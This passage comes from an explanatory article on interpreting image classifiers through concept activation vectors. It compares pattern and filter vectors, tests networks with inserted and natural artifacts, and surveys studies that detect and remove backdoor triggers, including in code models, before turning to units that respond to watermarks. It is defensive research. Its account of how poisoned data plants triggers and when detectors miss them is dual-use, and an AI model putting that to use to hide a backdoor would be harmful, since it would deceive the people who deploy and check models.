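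For the third set, they used FunnyBirds, a program that draws cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. They defined each of ten classes by a single part with a particular shape and colour, such as one type of yellow beak or red wing, and chose all the other parts at random. A network could therefore recognise the class only from that part. Each class had 500 training images and 100 test images.

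Deleting a bird's beak would produce an image unlike any in the training data, so the researchers created the version without the concept by replacing the defining part with another randomly chosen one and leaving the rest of the bird unchanged. The measured difference therefore combines the effect of adding one part with that of removing another. If both beaks are yellow, the effect of colour largely cancels, and the difference mainly reflects shape. Averaging over many replacements gives the defining part's effect relative to the typical alternative.

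The researchers first trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, three common convolutional networks, on these images. They later added larger convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

### Better separation, worse direction

At each of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers and on all three sets of images, the pattern CAV was significantly closer to the measured concept direction than the filter CAV from a support vector machine. The filter CAVs had higher AUCs overall. Pahde and colleagues found the same trends in the other convolutional networks and with filters from three other kinds of linear classifier. On real activations, then, the vector that better separates images with and without the artifact usually describes the artifact's effect on the activations less accurately.

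In the example with two correlated activations, the filter likewise separated the groups better, though its cosine similarity with the concept's direction was only 0.78. Results from the real networks provide evidence that their distractors are correlated strongly enough for the difference to matter.

The alignment test favours the pattern almost by definition, because the pattern and the measured direction are both differences between activations with and without the artifact. If the analyst computed both from the same pairs, the pattern would exactly equal the average of the measured changes. The vector with the highest possible alignment is also an average of those changes, after each has been scaled to the same length. The pattern's higher alignment is therefore not surprising. It is more informative that filters aligned poorly with the measured direction at every layer, even though they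 separated the images well.

*FastCAV* (2025) found a smaller gap. It describes a faster way to compute CAVs and compares it with support vector machines, using concepts from the labelled dataset used in *Network Dissection*. The two methods found similar directions across a variety of concepts, and the new one was about 46 times faster on average. This suggests that the choice of method matters less for some concepts and layers than for others. But two similar CAVs can both differ from the change that the concept causes, which only an insertion experiment measures.

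The experiment on bird images tested whether the direction matters in practice. The networks had to use the defining parts, so a TCAV score near 0.5, which indicates no influence, would be wrong. On VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all ten classes, while filter CAVs understated the networks' dependence on the parts. Most filter CAVs still classified over 90 per cent of unseen images correctly, so their poor TCAV scores did not come from a general failure to detect the parts.

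Pahde and colleagues traced the errors to particular places in the images. The sensitivity was concentrated on the wing or beak with pattern CAVs but scattered across the image with filter CAVs. For some wings on VGG16, the filter CAVs' negative values elsewhere outweighed the positive values on the wing and gave the total the wrong sign. Every method got a perfect score on ResNet18, where the sensitivity was positive across the whole 7-by-7 map and noise at a few positions could not change the sign of the total. A perfect TCAV score therefore doesn't show that a CAV has the right direction.

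### The strongest units and the scale of their activations

Pahde and colleagues examined the units with the largest absolute weights in each timestamp CAV to see what the CAV had picked up. For each unit, they found the images in which it contributed most to the network's prediction and cropped them to the region responsible. The top units in the pattern CAV responded mainly to timestamps, while those in the filter CAVs included some that responded to unrelated features. The top units also made up a larger share of the total weight in the pattern CAV than in the filter CAVs.

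These unrelated units may still help the filter by cancelling distractors, as the heartbeat measurement did in the example from brain imaging.

The scale of the activations explains part of the filters' error. In VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, the filter CAV differed most from the measured direction in the activations that varied most from image to image. The pattern CAV showed no such trend. The formula for the best separating weights predicts the filter CAV's trend, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on a high-variance activation even if the artifact changes it a great deal.

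Pahde and colleagues then tried to correct the scale of the activations before computing the CAVs at the last convolutional layer, by subtracting each activation's average, dividing each activation by its maximum, or both. This brought the filter CAVs closer to the measured direction, but not as close as the pattern CAVs, whose alignment did not depend on the treatment. The pattern CAVs were also better aligned in two vision transformers. Rescaling is an easy way to make a filter CAV represent a direction better, but it does not remove the correlations that turn the filter away from that direction.

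Pattern CAVs were also less affected by poor data. The researchers used the timestamp images and the penultimate layer of VGG16 to test the effect of having fewer known timestamp images and, separately, of labelling a growing share of clean images as having a timestamp. As the labels got worse, the filters' alignment fell rapidly, while the pattern's stayed high. The pattern is less affected by wrong labels because, if a share p of the supposed timestamp images is really clean, the difference of the means shrinks from h to (1 − p)h but keeps its direction. The boundary of a support vector machine depends on the images closest to it or on the wrong side of it, and these are likely to include the mislabelled ones.

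Directions can also be found without labels. The researchers applied CRAFT, which breaks activations down into recurring components, to the same layer. They compared every component with the measured direction of the timestamp. The best component matched it better than the support vector machine's CAV did, but not as well as the pattern CAV. Without inserted artifacts, a person would have to inspect the components and choose one, and there might not be one for the timestamp.

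### Pasted artifacts and natural ones

Researchers who insert an artifact into an image know exactly what they added, but an artifact that was already in a photograph may not have the same effect. Pahde and colleagues came closest to natural artifacts when they cut band-aids, rulers and skin markings out of some ISIC2019 photographs and pasted them into others. They measured how much this reduced the networks' accuracy. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, first without the artifact and then with it in every image.

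| Network | Brightness (X-rays) | Timestamp (skin) | Pasted band-aid (skin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78 → 50 | 82 → 28 | 83 → 75 |
| ResNet50 | 77 → 48 | 85 → 51 | 87 → 82 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79 → 46 | 87 → 55 | 88 → 83 |
| Vision transformer | 73 → 38 | 88 → 67 | 89 → 82 |

The timestamp lowered accuracy by 21 to 54 percentage points and the band-aid by only 5 to 8. On VGG16, pasted rulers and skin markings had effects similar to the band-aid's, reducing accuracy from 83 per cent to 72 and 75 per cent respectively. The networks may rely less on natural artifacts than on planted ones, but differences in how the test images were made could also explain these results. The timestamps were added by the same procedure in training and testing, whereas the networks were trained on real photographs of band-aids and tested on cut-out copies. If the networks recognise the copies less reliably,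 the test understates their response to real band-aids.

The drop in accuracy also depends on which class an artifact pushes images towards, so it doesn't reliably measure how strongly a network responds. Band-aids usually appear next to benign lesions, so adding one to an image of a benign lesion may push it further towards its correct class, which doesn't affect accuracy. A timestamp pushes images towards melanoma, which is the wrong class for most kinds of lesion.

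TCAV isn't a simple substitute, even when it uses the measured change in each image as the direction. For the timestamp in ResNet50, the score differed from 0.5 by only 0.04, although inserting the timestamp lowered accuracy from 85 to 51 per cent. This is probably because TCAV tests only very small steps, and inserting a timestamp is a large one. To find out how a visible artifact affects a prediction, it is better to insert the artifact and look at the prediction.

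Cutting out an artifact requires deciding which pixels belong to it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues describe an automatic method that traces a detector's score back through the network to the pixels that contributed to it, then keeps those whose contribution exceeds a threshold. If the network responds to only part of a band-aid, the resulting mask may leave out the rest. The pasted version would then contain mainly the parts that the detector recognises, which could make its response to band-aids look more consistent than it is.

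Their results for the microscope circle show how this can happen. The computed masks overlapped poorly with the true area of the artifact because the networks responded mainly to the circle's border. In real microscope images, the border is part of the artifact. But a rectangular patch pasted into a photograph also has a sharp border, which a natural object in the same place might not have. A detector trained on such patches could learn to respond to the edges, and the paired difference would include that response with no sign of a problem.

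Earlier work found evidence that networks can process artificial images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined feature visualisations, images that a computer generates from random noise to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If a visualisation for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same units as photographs of cats. The paper compared these activations layer by layer and found that the network largely processed visualisations and photographs along different paths.

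Geirhos and colleagues also altered a ResNet-50 by adding filters that were inactive for ordinary photographs but active for visualisations. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. A unit's response to an artificial image therefore may not mean the same thing as its response to a photograph, even when the network performs well on photographs. A photograph with an added timestamp is much closer to a natural image than a visualisation generated from noise is, so these results are a reason to check insertion experiments rather than evidence against them.

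One such check is to paste in a control patch of the same size and position, such as a grey square instead of a yellow one. Subtracting the response to the control removes much of the effect of the patch's edges and of hiding what is under the patch. The bird images already include a similar control, because the program draws both versions of the bird in full, without seams, and replaces the removed part with a different one. However, the result depends on the choice of control, just as the measured direction for a beak depends on which beak replaces it.

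Inserted artifacts vary less than natural ones. Inserting one style of timestamp tests the response only to that style. Natural artifacts are more varied; rulers, for example, differ in colour, length and angle, and may be blurred or partly outside the picture. Images with a natural artifact may also differ from other images in other ways. Photographs with rulers might mostly come from one clinic, with its own camera and lighting, and a detector trained on them could respond to the lighting as well. Pasting a ruler into a picture from another clinic would reveal this, because the detector's score would rise less than expected. But this experiment wouldn't measure how often the clinic's lighting alone raises the score of a picture without a ruler.

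## How backdoored networks respond to their triggers

Researchers know that a backdoored network has learned its trigger, because almost every image with the trigger gets the attacker's label. When they paste a ruler into a photograph, they often don't know whether the network learned to use rulers. Backdoored networks are therefore the best place to see what a strong learned response looks like in the activations. They are also an extreme case, since a trigger has to override the other evidence in the picture.

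### Finding poisoned images without knowing the trigger

The study of triggers through activations began with attempts to clean training sets. The defender has labelled images, some of which an attacker may have altered and relabelled, but doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Without examples of the trigger, the defender can't compute a CAV for it and has to find a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the altered images from the clean ones.

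In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for two groups of images within each class.

1. Train a network on the untrusted images.
2. Record the activations of every training image in the last hidden layer, and sort the images by class.
3. Within each class, compress the activations to ten numbers per image, using a method that looks for independent sources of variation.
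4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

They tested this on handwritten digits by inverting a small pattern of pixels in one corner and relabelling each altered digit as the next one up. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the clusters separated altered from unaltered images with 99.97 per cent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6 per cent accurate, so most of the separation came from what the network computed. On traffic signs with a sticky-note trigger like the one Gu and colleagues used, the clusters were 100 per cent accurate.

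The last step is hard because k-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean. Poisoned classes usually split in proportion to the share of poisoned images, for example 85 to 15. Clean classes split more evenly, but two of them split 70 to 30. A defender who thought up to a third of a class might be poisoned, and discarded any cluster smaller than that, would have discarded clean images from both. Scores for how well two clusters fit the data also overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

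Chen and colleagues had more success with retraining. They trained a new network without the suspect cluster, then used it to classify the excluded images. For the digits 0 to 5, it assigned 90 to 98 per cent of the images in poisoned clusters to the digit they actually showed, whereas it gave most images in clean clusters their existing label.

This result also shows that the two clusters differ in more than the trigger. An altered 3 labeled "4" still has the shape of a 3, and its activations reflect that. When Chen and colleagues plotted altered digits alongside genuine ones, the altered digits lay close to the genuine digits of their original class. Part of the distance between the clusters therefore comes from the difference between a 3 and a 4, and would exist without any trigger.

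Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every image an outlier score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For the images with one label, the score is

τᵢ = ((a(xᵢ) − ā)·v)²

where ā is their average activation vector and v is the direction in which their activations vary most. The square is there because v has no natural sign, so a poisoned image may lie on either side of the average. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. If ε is the largest share of poisoned images the defender expects, Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times that share to be safe.

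The method works only if v points towards the poisoned images. Suppose they make up a share ε of the class, and that their average activations differ from the clean average by the vector Δ. The covariance matrix of the mixed class is then

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. If that is large enough, this line becomes the direction of greatest variance. Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the groups, with an error rate below ε in each, whenever

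‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance that either group has in any direction. At a share of 10 per cent, the gap must be about 7.7 standard deviations, and at 1 per cent about 24.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work when the gap is smaller.

They tested the score on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small colour training photographs in each of ten classes. The triggers were a single coloured pixel, an X or an L. Adding altered airplane images to the bird class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207, as expected if the poison added variance mainly in one direction.

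Poisoned images were easier to find when the network had learned the trigger better. With 250 altered images in the bird class, one trigger worked on 74.2 per cent of test images, and the removal step missed 57 of the 250. With 500 altered images, the same trigger worked on 89.8 per cent, and the step missed 7. After retraining, the network classified 1.5 per cent of test images with the trigger as the target class, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network that had never seen poisoned data. The score did not work on raw pixels, and neither the length of the activation vector nor its projection on a random direction separated the groups well.

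*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code, where the attacks succeeded every time even with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned. Poisoning is harder to detect with the score at such small shares, because the added variance shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Some attacks also reduce the separation between the activations of clean and triggered images, so the near-perfect results from 2018 don't apply to every backdoor.

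### The same patch with true and false labels

Both methods look for images that don't fit their label, so they might not find an artifact in correctly labelled images. Anders and colleagues tested this by making two versions of CIFAR-10 with the same static 3-by-3-pixel grey patch. In the Clever Hans version, they put the patch on 25 per cent of the airplane images and left the labels unchanged. In the backdoor version, they put it on 10 per cent of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". They trained a simple convolutional network on each version, computed the outlier score from *Spectral Signatures* for every image, and checked how well the score picked out the images with the patch.

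| | Clever Hans patch | Backdoor patch |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the patch | 25% of airplanes | 10% of all images |
| Labels of those images | unchanged | changed to "airplane" |
| AUC of the outlier score | barely above 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 49.1% | 46.6% |

The score ranked the backdoored images perfectly but did little better than chance on the others. Anders and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the result for their coloured digits. The network must respond strongly to the patch to classify a frog as an airplane, but it can recognise a real airplane without the patch.

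The covariance formula shows how a difference in strength can lead to such a large difference in AUC. Suppose clean airplane images have a variance of 4 along a direction that reflects the background and 1 along the direction of the patch. If 10 per cent of the images carry a backdoor patch, and the patched and clean means are 8 apart along the patch direction, the variance in that direction rises to about 1 + 0.09 × 64 = 6.8. This exceeds 4, so v points along the patch direction. The average patched image then lies 7.2 from the mean of all the images, and the average clean image lies 0.8 from it.

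If a Clever Hans patch appears on 25 per cent of the images with a gap of 3, the variance in its direction rises to 1 + 0.19 × 9 = 2.7. This is still below 4, so the score measures how unusual the background is. If backgrounds are independent of the patch, the AUC is exactly 0.5, and the images at the top of the ranking are airplanes in odd surroundings. A detector trained on labelled examples of the patch would reach an AUC of about 0.98 with the same activations, so an AUC near 0.5 on the outlier score does not mean that the network failed to register the patch.

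The AUC of 1.0 may also be due to the relabelled frogs and trucks, which are odd among airplanes with or without a patch, as the altered digits were in the clustering experiment. Anders and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the score finds odd images within a class and doesn't detect the artifact itself. A third version of the data, with relabelled images and no patch, would show how much the frogs and trucks contribute. However, the network might not learn to call such images airplanes, since nothing in them would indicate the false label.

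The backdoored network was also trained on four times as many patched images, 5,000 (a tenth of the training set) rather than 1,250 (a quarter of the airplanes), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. If all 5,000 were labeled as airplanes, about half the images with that label had the patch. The common mean would then lie midway between the patched and unpatched images, and the squared score would be about the same for both, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 1.0. The patched images were probably a minority of the set the researchers ranked.

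Finally, the networks were weak and misclassified about half of the images. Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the networks that Tran and colleagues trained reached 92 to 93 per cent. The weak networks might have learned only a few rough features, and the Clever Hans result could differ in better ones. A network may also fail to learn an artifact that appears in correctly labelled images. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20 per cent of the training images of a different digit for each network. They then coloured every image in the validation set. For most digits, the network tended to classify coloured images as the digit that had been coloured in training, but for 2 and 4 it learned the colour barely or not at all.

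The difference between 1.0 and 0.5 is large enough that relabelling very likely matters. Most natural artifacts occur with correct labels, so the backdoor result is a poor guide to how well activations reveal them.

### Single units in clean and backdoored networks

Comparing each image with a copy that has the trigger added, as in the insertion experiments described earlier, is a better way to measure the response to the trigger alone. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) plotted the activation of one unit in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, for clean images and for the same images with a patch trigger. The two distributions were almost the same in a clean network but clearly different in the backdoored one. Both networks received the same images and trigger, so the difference between the networks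 came from training. One unit is only an illustration, though, and the researchers could have chosen it because it showed the effect well.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, studied more units and more attacks. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with eleven kinds of backdoor, including patches, colour filters, reflections and slight distortions of the whole image. For each network, they used Shap, a method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a prediction, to find the 1 per cent of units in the 12th layer that contributed most on triggered images. They then compared these units' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. As a control, they did the same with a clean network and a patch it had not been trained to respond to.

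In the clean network, the distributions of activations were indistinguishable for images with and without the patch. In the backdoored networks, the distributions were far apart, and Cheng and colleagues report much higher activations on triggered images.

The researchers chose the units by their importance on triggered images, which could exaggerate the effect. With so many images, chance alone would add little. If the trigger had no effect on any unit and someone picked the 1 per cent with the largest apparent increase, the average increase in those units would be about 0.12 standard deviations, too small to see in a plot. The control also shows that the selection procedure doesn't create a gap by itself. However, the result describes a small group of units picked for their role in the backdoor. It doesn't show how a typical unit in the layer responds, or how well someone without the trigger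 could find the units that matter to the backdoor.

The control is less convincing for some of the other triggers. A small patch changes about nine pixels, but a colour filter changes every pixel, so even a clean network may respond quite differently to a filtered photograph. Running each trigger through the clean network would show how much of the gap comes from the visible change to the image and how much from the backdoor.

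The plots also show combinations of units rather than single units. Cheng and colleagues combined the selected units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. If clean and triggered images differ a lot, the leading component will tend to lie along that difference. Its sign is arbitrary, so a plot of it can show that the two groups are separated but not that triggered images have higher activations. The effect of cutting off high activations is better evidence for that.

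Some units that respond to a trigger also help classify clean images. Cheng and colleagues call these hybrid units and say they are one reason earlier defences fail, since removing such a unit damages normal classification and keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. Like the unit that responded to both yellow squares and taxis, a hybrid unit can give false alarms on clean images.

### Cutting off and correcting the response

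The high activations could be a side effect of the wrong classification rather than its cause. Researchers have tested this by changing the activations, as in the ski resort experiment.

UNIT does so by placing an upper limit on each unit:

â = min(a, σ)

where a is the unit's activation and σ its limit. Activations below the limit stay as they are. Cheng and colleagues start with a loose limit, four standard deviations above the unit's mean on clean images. They then lower the limits step by step, using an objective that rewards low limits as well as correct classification of clean images. If accuracy on a separate set of clean images drops by more than 2 percentage points, the procedure halves the reward for low limits; otherwise it doubles it. This takes about 50 steps and 5 per cent of the clean training data, and the procedure never sees an image with the trigger.

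Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, the activation limits reduced the average share of triggered images classified as the target class from 98.4 to 3.2 per cent. The highest remaining rate was 15.0 per cent, for an attack that started at 82.8 per cent. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3 to 91.8 per cent. Since the limits only remove high values, these results are good evidence that the backdoors depended on high activations in at least some units.

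A simpler version, which applies the same rule to every unit, shows how much clean and triggered activations can overlap. Cheng and colleagues tried it on DFST, an attack that worked on 99.8 per cent of images.

| Upper limit | Triggered images sent to the target class | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 92.3% |
| 3.5 standard deviations above the mean | about 20% | about 90% |
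| 1.5 standard deviations above the mean | about 4% | about 40% |
| Chosen separately for each unit | 4.0% | 91.6% |

A fifth of the attacks still succeeded under the loose limit, which kept every activation inside a range that includes almost all clean values. In those attacks, the trigger did not depend only on values that clean images never produce. Tightening all the limits stopped most of them but also made the network useless for ordinary pictures. Setting separate limits for different units avoided this problem, which suggests that only some units needed tight ones. A defender who used one threshold for all units would have to either miss some triggers or disturb many clean images.

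The success rate of an attack is an incomplete measure because it counts only images classified as the target class. If the network classified a ship as an airplane, the target class, before the defence and as a frog afterwards, the defence counts as a success. To conclude that the high activations were the whole cause of the error, one would want the network to classify the ship correctly once they are removed.

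Li and colleagues measured exactly this. Their starting point is batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit using a stored mean m and variance v:

a(x) = γ(w·x − m)/√v + β

Here w contains the unit's weights, and γ and β are a learned scale and offset. Suppose the trigger only adds the same vector e to every input. The unit's weighted sum then rises by w·e, and replacing the stored mean m with m + w·e cancels the rise exactly. After this replacement, the unit responds to an image with the trigger as it previously did to the same image without it.

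They proved a more general result for a network with one hidden layer and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The share of triggered images classified correctly rises steadily as the correction moves their distribution back towards the clean one. The proof assumes that the classifier and the attack both work more than half the time, and that the trigger doesn't make the images more varied.

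In practice, the defender has to estimate the trigger. Li and colleagues do this with existing methods, which search for a small change that makes the network assign clean images to one class. They add the estimated trigger to clean images and adjust the location, scale and extreme values of each unit's activations until the histogram of those activations matches the one for clean images. This leaves the original weights unchanged. The system uses the corrected network only when the original predicts the suspected target class. If the corrected network predicts a different class, the system flags the image as triggered and uses the new prediction.

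Li and colleagues found that correcting the activation distributions returned triggered images to their original classes. This is persuasive evidence that the altered activations cause the misclassification and aren't just a side effect, because the procedure adjusts only the histograms and isn't rewarded for classifying triggered images correctly. But the method corrects units throughout the network, including any that the trigger shifts but later layers ignore, so it can't show which units matter.

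### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

Limits and corrections act on one unit at a time. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single direction could account for a backdoor. They studied vision transformers, so their results may not apply to the convolutional networks above. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a token. It uses an additional token, [CLS], to collect information from the whole image and predict the class. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream.

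The researchers assumed full knowledge of the trigger, so at each layer they could average the paired differences hᵢ, as in the insertion experiments. This average, r, is a pattern CAV computed from matched images.

They computed r for publicly available networks backdoored with several kinds of trigger. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose images are increasingly varied. The averages below cover the 33 networks in which the attack originally worked at least 90 per cent of the time.

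Adding r to the activations of clean images should imitate the trigger, and subtracting it from those of triggered images should cancel it. When Karayalçin and colleagues added r to all the tokens at one layer, the network assigned 93.7 per cent of clean images to the target class, almost as many as with the real trigger. Subtracting r was less effective, and restored the correct class for 53.8 per cent of triggered images. When they changed only the [CLS] token, the figures fell to 67.6 per cent for addition and 21.3 per cent for subtraction.

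Subtracting r takes the same amount away from every image, although the trigger may have a larger effect on some than on others. The researchers therefore also removed the direction from the network's weights. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ has length one. After this change, the matrix can't write anything along r̂, whatever the image contains. The table shows the effect, with the original percentage first.

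| Images | Triggered images sent to the target class | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 2.6 → 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 99.0 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |

The higher figure for CIFAR-100 comes from one attack, which blends a picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. For every other attack, the success rate fell below 5 per cent. Afterwards, the networks classified fewer triggered images correctly than clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the trigger hiding or distorting the picture.

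This is stronger causal evidence than the steering results alone, because removing one direction eliminated most of the backdoor and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It is consistent with the finding that single units can be hybrid. Suppose the trigger raises two units by 2 each, and a car wheel raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. Both units respond to both features, so switching either one off damages the response to wheels. But the two changes, (2, 2) and (2, −2), are perpendicular, so removing the direction (1, 1) cancels the trigger's effect without changing the wheel's.

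The layer at which the direction starts to work depends on the trigger. For a fixed patch or a blended picture, changing all the tokens worked from the earliest layers, but changing just the [CLS] token worked only in later layers. The parts of a fixed pattern fall on different patches of the image, and the network seems to need several layers to combine them. Subtler triggers that slightly distort the whole image reached the [CLS] token earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to detect them in each patch separately. The curves for the same attack were similar across datasets, and two other transformer designs gave similar results.

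None of these interventions measures how many clean images would score high along the backdoor direction. Accuracy on clean images is not a good substitute, because it is an average and could stay the same even if a few unusual clean images scored as high as triggered ones.

Karayalçin and colleagues did find that images without the trigger could move along the backdoor direction. They made tiny changes to clean images so that the network would misclassify them, without aiming for any particular class. On CIFAR-100, few of these images ended up in the attacker's class. But for two subtle triggers, one that warps the image and one that reduces its range of colours, those few had moved noticeably further along the direction in the middle layers than the other altered images. For a visible patch, the difference was smaller, appeared only in the final layers, and may simply reflect the predicted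 class. Because the altered images came from a search for errors, we can't infer from them how often ordinary photographs move along this direction.

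## Ordinary images that score high for artifacts

Unedited photographs can also score high on an artifact detector, even in a network that nobody has tampered with. These cases are harder to study than triggers and pasted timestamps, because there is no second version of the picture to compare with and often no reliable label. There are four possible explanations: the artifact is there but nobody labelled it, something in the picture resembles it, the artifact usually appears in that kind of scene, or the activations are extreme for an unrelated reason.

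### Testing the four explanations

The unedited stop sign photograph scored 1.8 on the yellow-square detector. Suppose the average clean photograph scores −0.5. An analyst can check whether a real yellow sticker on the sign caused the high score by looking for one, covering it and running the picture through the network again. Looking alone isn't enough, because a picture can contain a sticker but score high for another reason.

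If the score comes from the yellow taxi behind the sign, covering the taxi lowers the score just as covering a sticker would. Only a person looking at the region can tell which it is. Pasting the taxi into an unrelated scene shows whether it raises the score by itself, and repainting it blue shows whether the colour is responsible. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of such a resemblance, between zebras and lionfish, which both have black and white stripes. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the pictures that strongly activated the output for one animal also activated the output for the other.

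The scene can also raise the score. A detector for rulers might respond to the lighting of the clinic where the pictures with rulers were taken. If most of the training pictures with yellow squares came from one street, other photographs of that street could score high without a square. Bykov and colleagues found that the "Siberian husky" output of their ResNet18 was high for some images with snowy backgrounds. One could test whether snow is responsible by comparing photographs of the same places, without dogs, in winter and summer.

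Finally, the picture may activate many units strongly, for example because of glare or a dense texture. If the detector's direction has length one and there is no offset, the score is the length of the activation vector times the cosine of the angle between that vector and the direction. A score of 1.8 can come from a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.9, or from a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.2. To tell these apart, the analyst can score the picture on random directions or unrelated detectors. If many of those scores are also far outside their usual range, the picture's activations are extreme in general.

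The table shows what to expect if only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Cover the suspected region | Paste the region into another scene | Score other pictures of the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled artifact | Score falls | Score rises | Mostly ordinary |
| Something similar | Score falls | Score rises | Mostly ordinary |
| Usual scene | Little change | Little change | High |
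| Extreme activations | Little change, unless the region causes them | Little change, unless the region causes them | Ordinary, unless they share the cause |

Several explanations may apply at once. The score of 1.8 is 2.3 above the average. If covering a sticker lowers it to 0.9, the sticker accounts for 0.9 of the difference and something else must account for the other 1.4. The cover itself can change the score, so this test needs a control too, such as an identical cover elsewhere in the picture.

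### Units that detect watermarks

Watermarks are a good test case because many ImageNet photographs have them but ImageNet has no class for them, so classifying the images doesn't obviously require a watermark detector. Bykov and colleagues still found such detectors in networks trained on ImageNet by looking for units unlike the others in the same layer. Their method doesn't require the training images.

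1. For each unit, generate a few images from noise that activate it as strongly as possible.
2. Run these images through the network and record the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives a list of numbers, rᵢ, for unit i.
3. Calculate the distance between each pair of units from the angle between their lists:

d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

4. Flag the units that are more isolated than their neighbours are.

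For example, suppose a layer has one unit for wheels, one for trucks and one for written characters. The wheel unit's images produce activations of (8, 6, 0) in the three units, the truck unit's produce (6, 9, 0) and the character unit's produce (0, 1, 7). The wheel and truck units are 0.17 apart, while the character unit is 0.68 from the wheel unit and 0.66 from the truck unit, so the character unit is the outlier.

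Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tested whether the method could pick out the digit outputs. The AUC was 0.87 with the version of the distance described above and the outlier detector they later used on ordinary networks. The test was fairly easy, since white digits on a black background look nothing like photographs.

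They then applied the method to the 512 units in the layer before the output of a ResNet18. It flagged about 1 per cent of them, including unit 154, whose generated images contained patterns like Chinese characters. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that images generated from noise can be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs, so the researchers also tested the unit on 998 ImageNet photographs. They copied each photograph and added seven characters, chosen at random from the 20 most common in Chinese, at a random position in the copy. Unit 154 separated the copies from the originals with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer.

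The pairing rules out the scenes as an explanation, and because the characters were random, the unit can't have relied on one particular word or logo. An AUC of 0.94 means the characters' effect was large relative to ordinary differences between photographs. But the text always had the same font size, and the result may not hold for much smaller or fainter watermarks.

The units closest to unit 154 were also sensitive to the characters. In MobileNetV2, the method flagged 13 of 1,280 units, and the images generated for four of them had similar patterns. In DenseNet121, it flagged ten of 1,024, including unit 768, another detector of Chinese characters. It flagged unit 427, which detects Latin text, only when the researchers raised the number of flagged units to 35. Unit 427's AUC was 0.84, and still 0.81 after they retrained the whole network to classify chest X-rays.

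Most of the flagged units had no clear connection to watermarks. In a ResNet50 version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the most isolated unit responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural concepts. The method may also fail when an artifact is common. Bykov and colleagues point out that if many units in a layer respond to watermarks, none of them will be unusual.

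### How many classes respond to watermarks

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) repeated the insertion test on 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Eighteen were convolutional, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and several versions of ResNet and VGG, and two were vision transformers. The researchers inserted Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals as well as Chinese characters. They measured the response of each of the 1,000 class outputs and of every unit in the preceding layer.

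The classes most sensitive to Latin, Hindi and numeric text included "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is a reasonable clue. Chinese characters produced much higher AUCs, and the classes they affected most had no particular connection with text. Researchers already knew about "carton", and Bykov, Müller and Höhne added others, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Any inserted text hides part of the picture, so the other scripts are useful controls. They are imperfect because Chinese characters tend to have more strokes and so change more pixels at the same font size, but stroke density wouldn't explain why brooms and safes are affected more than most other classes.

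In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. This doesn't mean that a watermark makes 285 classes more likely. The researchers measured sensitivity as

d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

so an output that falls whenever a watermark appears counts as much as one that rises. An AUC of 0.04, for example, gives d = 0.96. The count also depends on how large d has to be for an output to count as sensitive.

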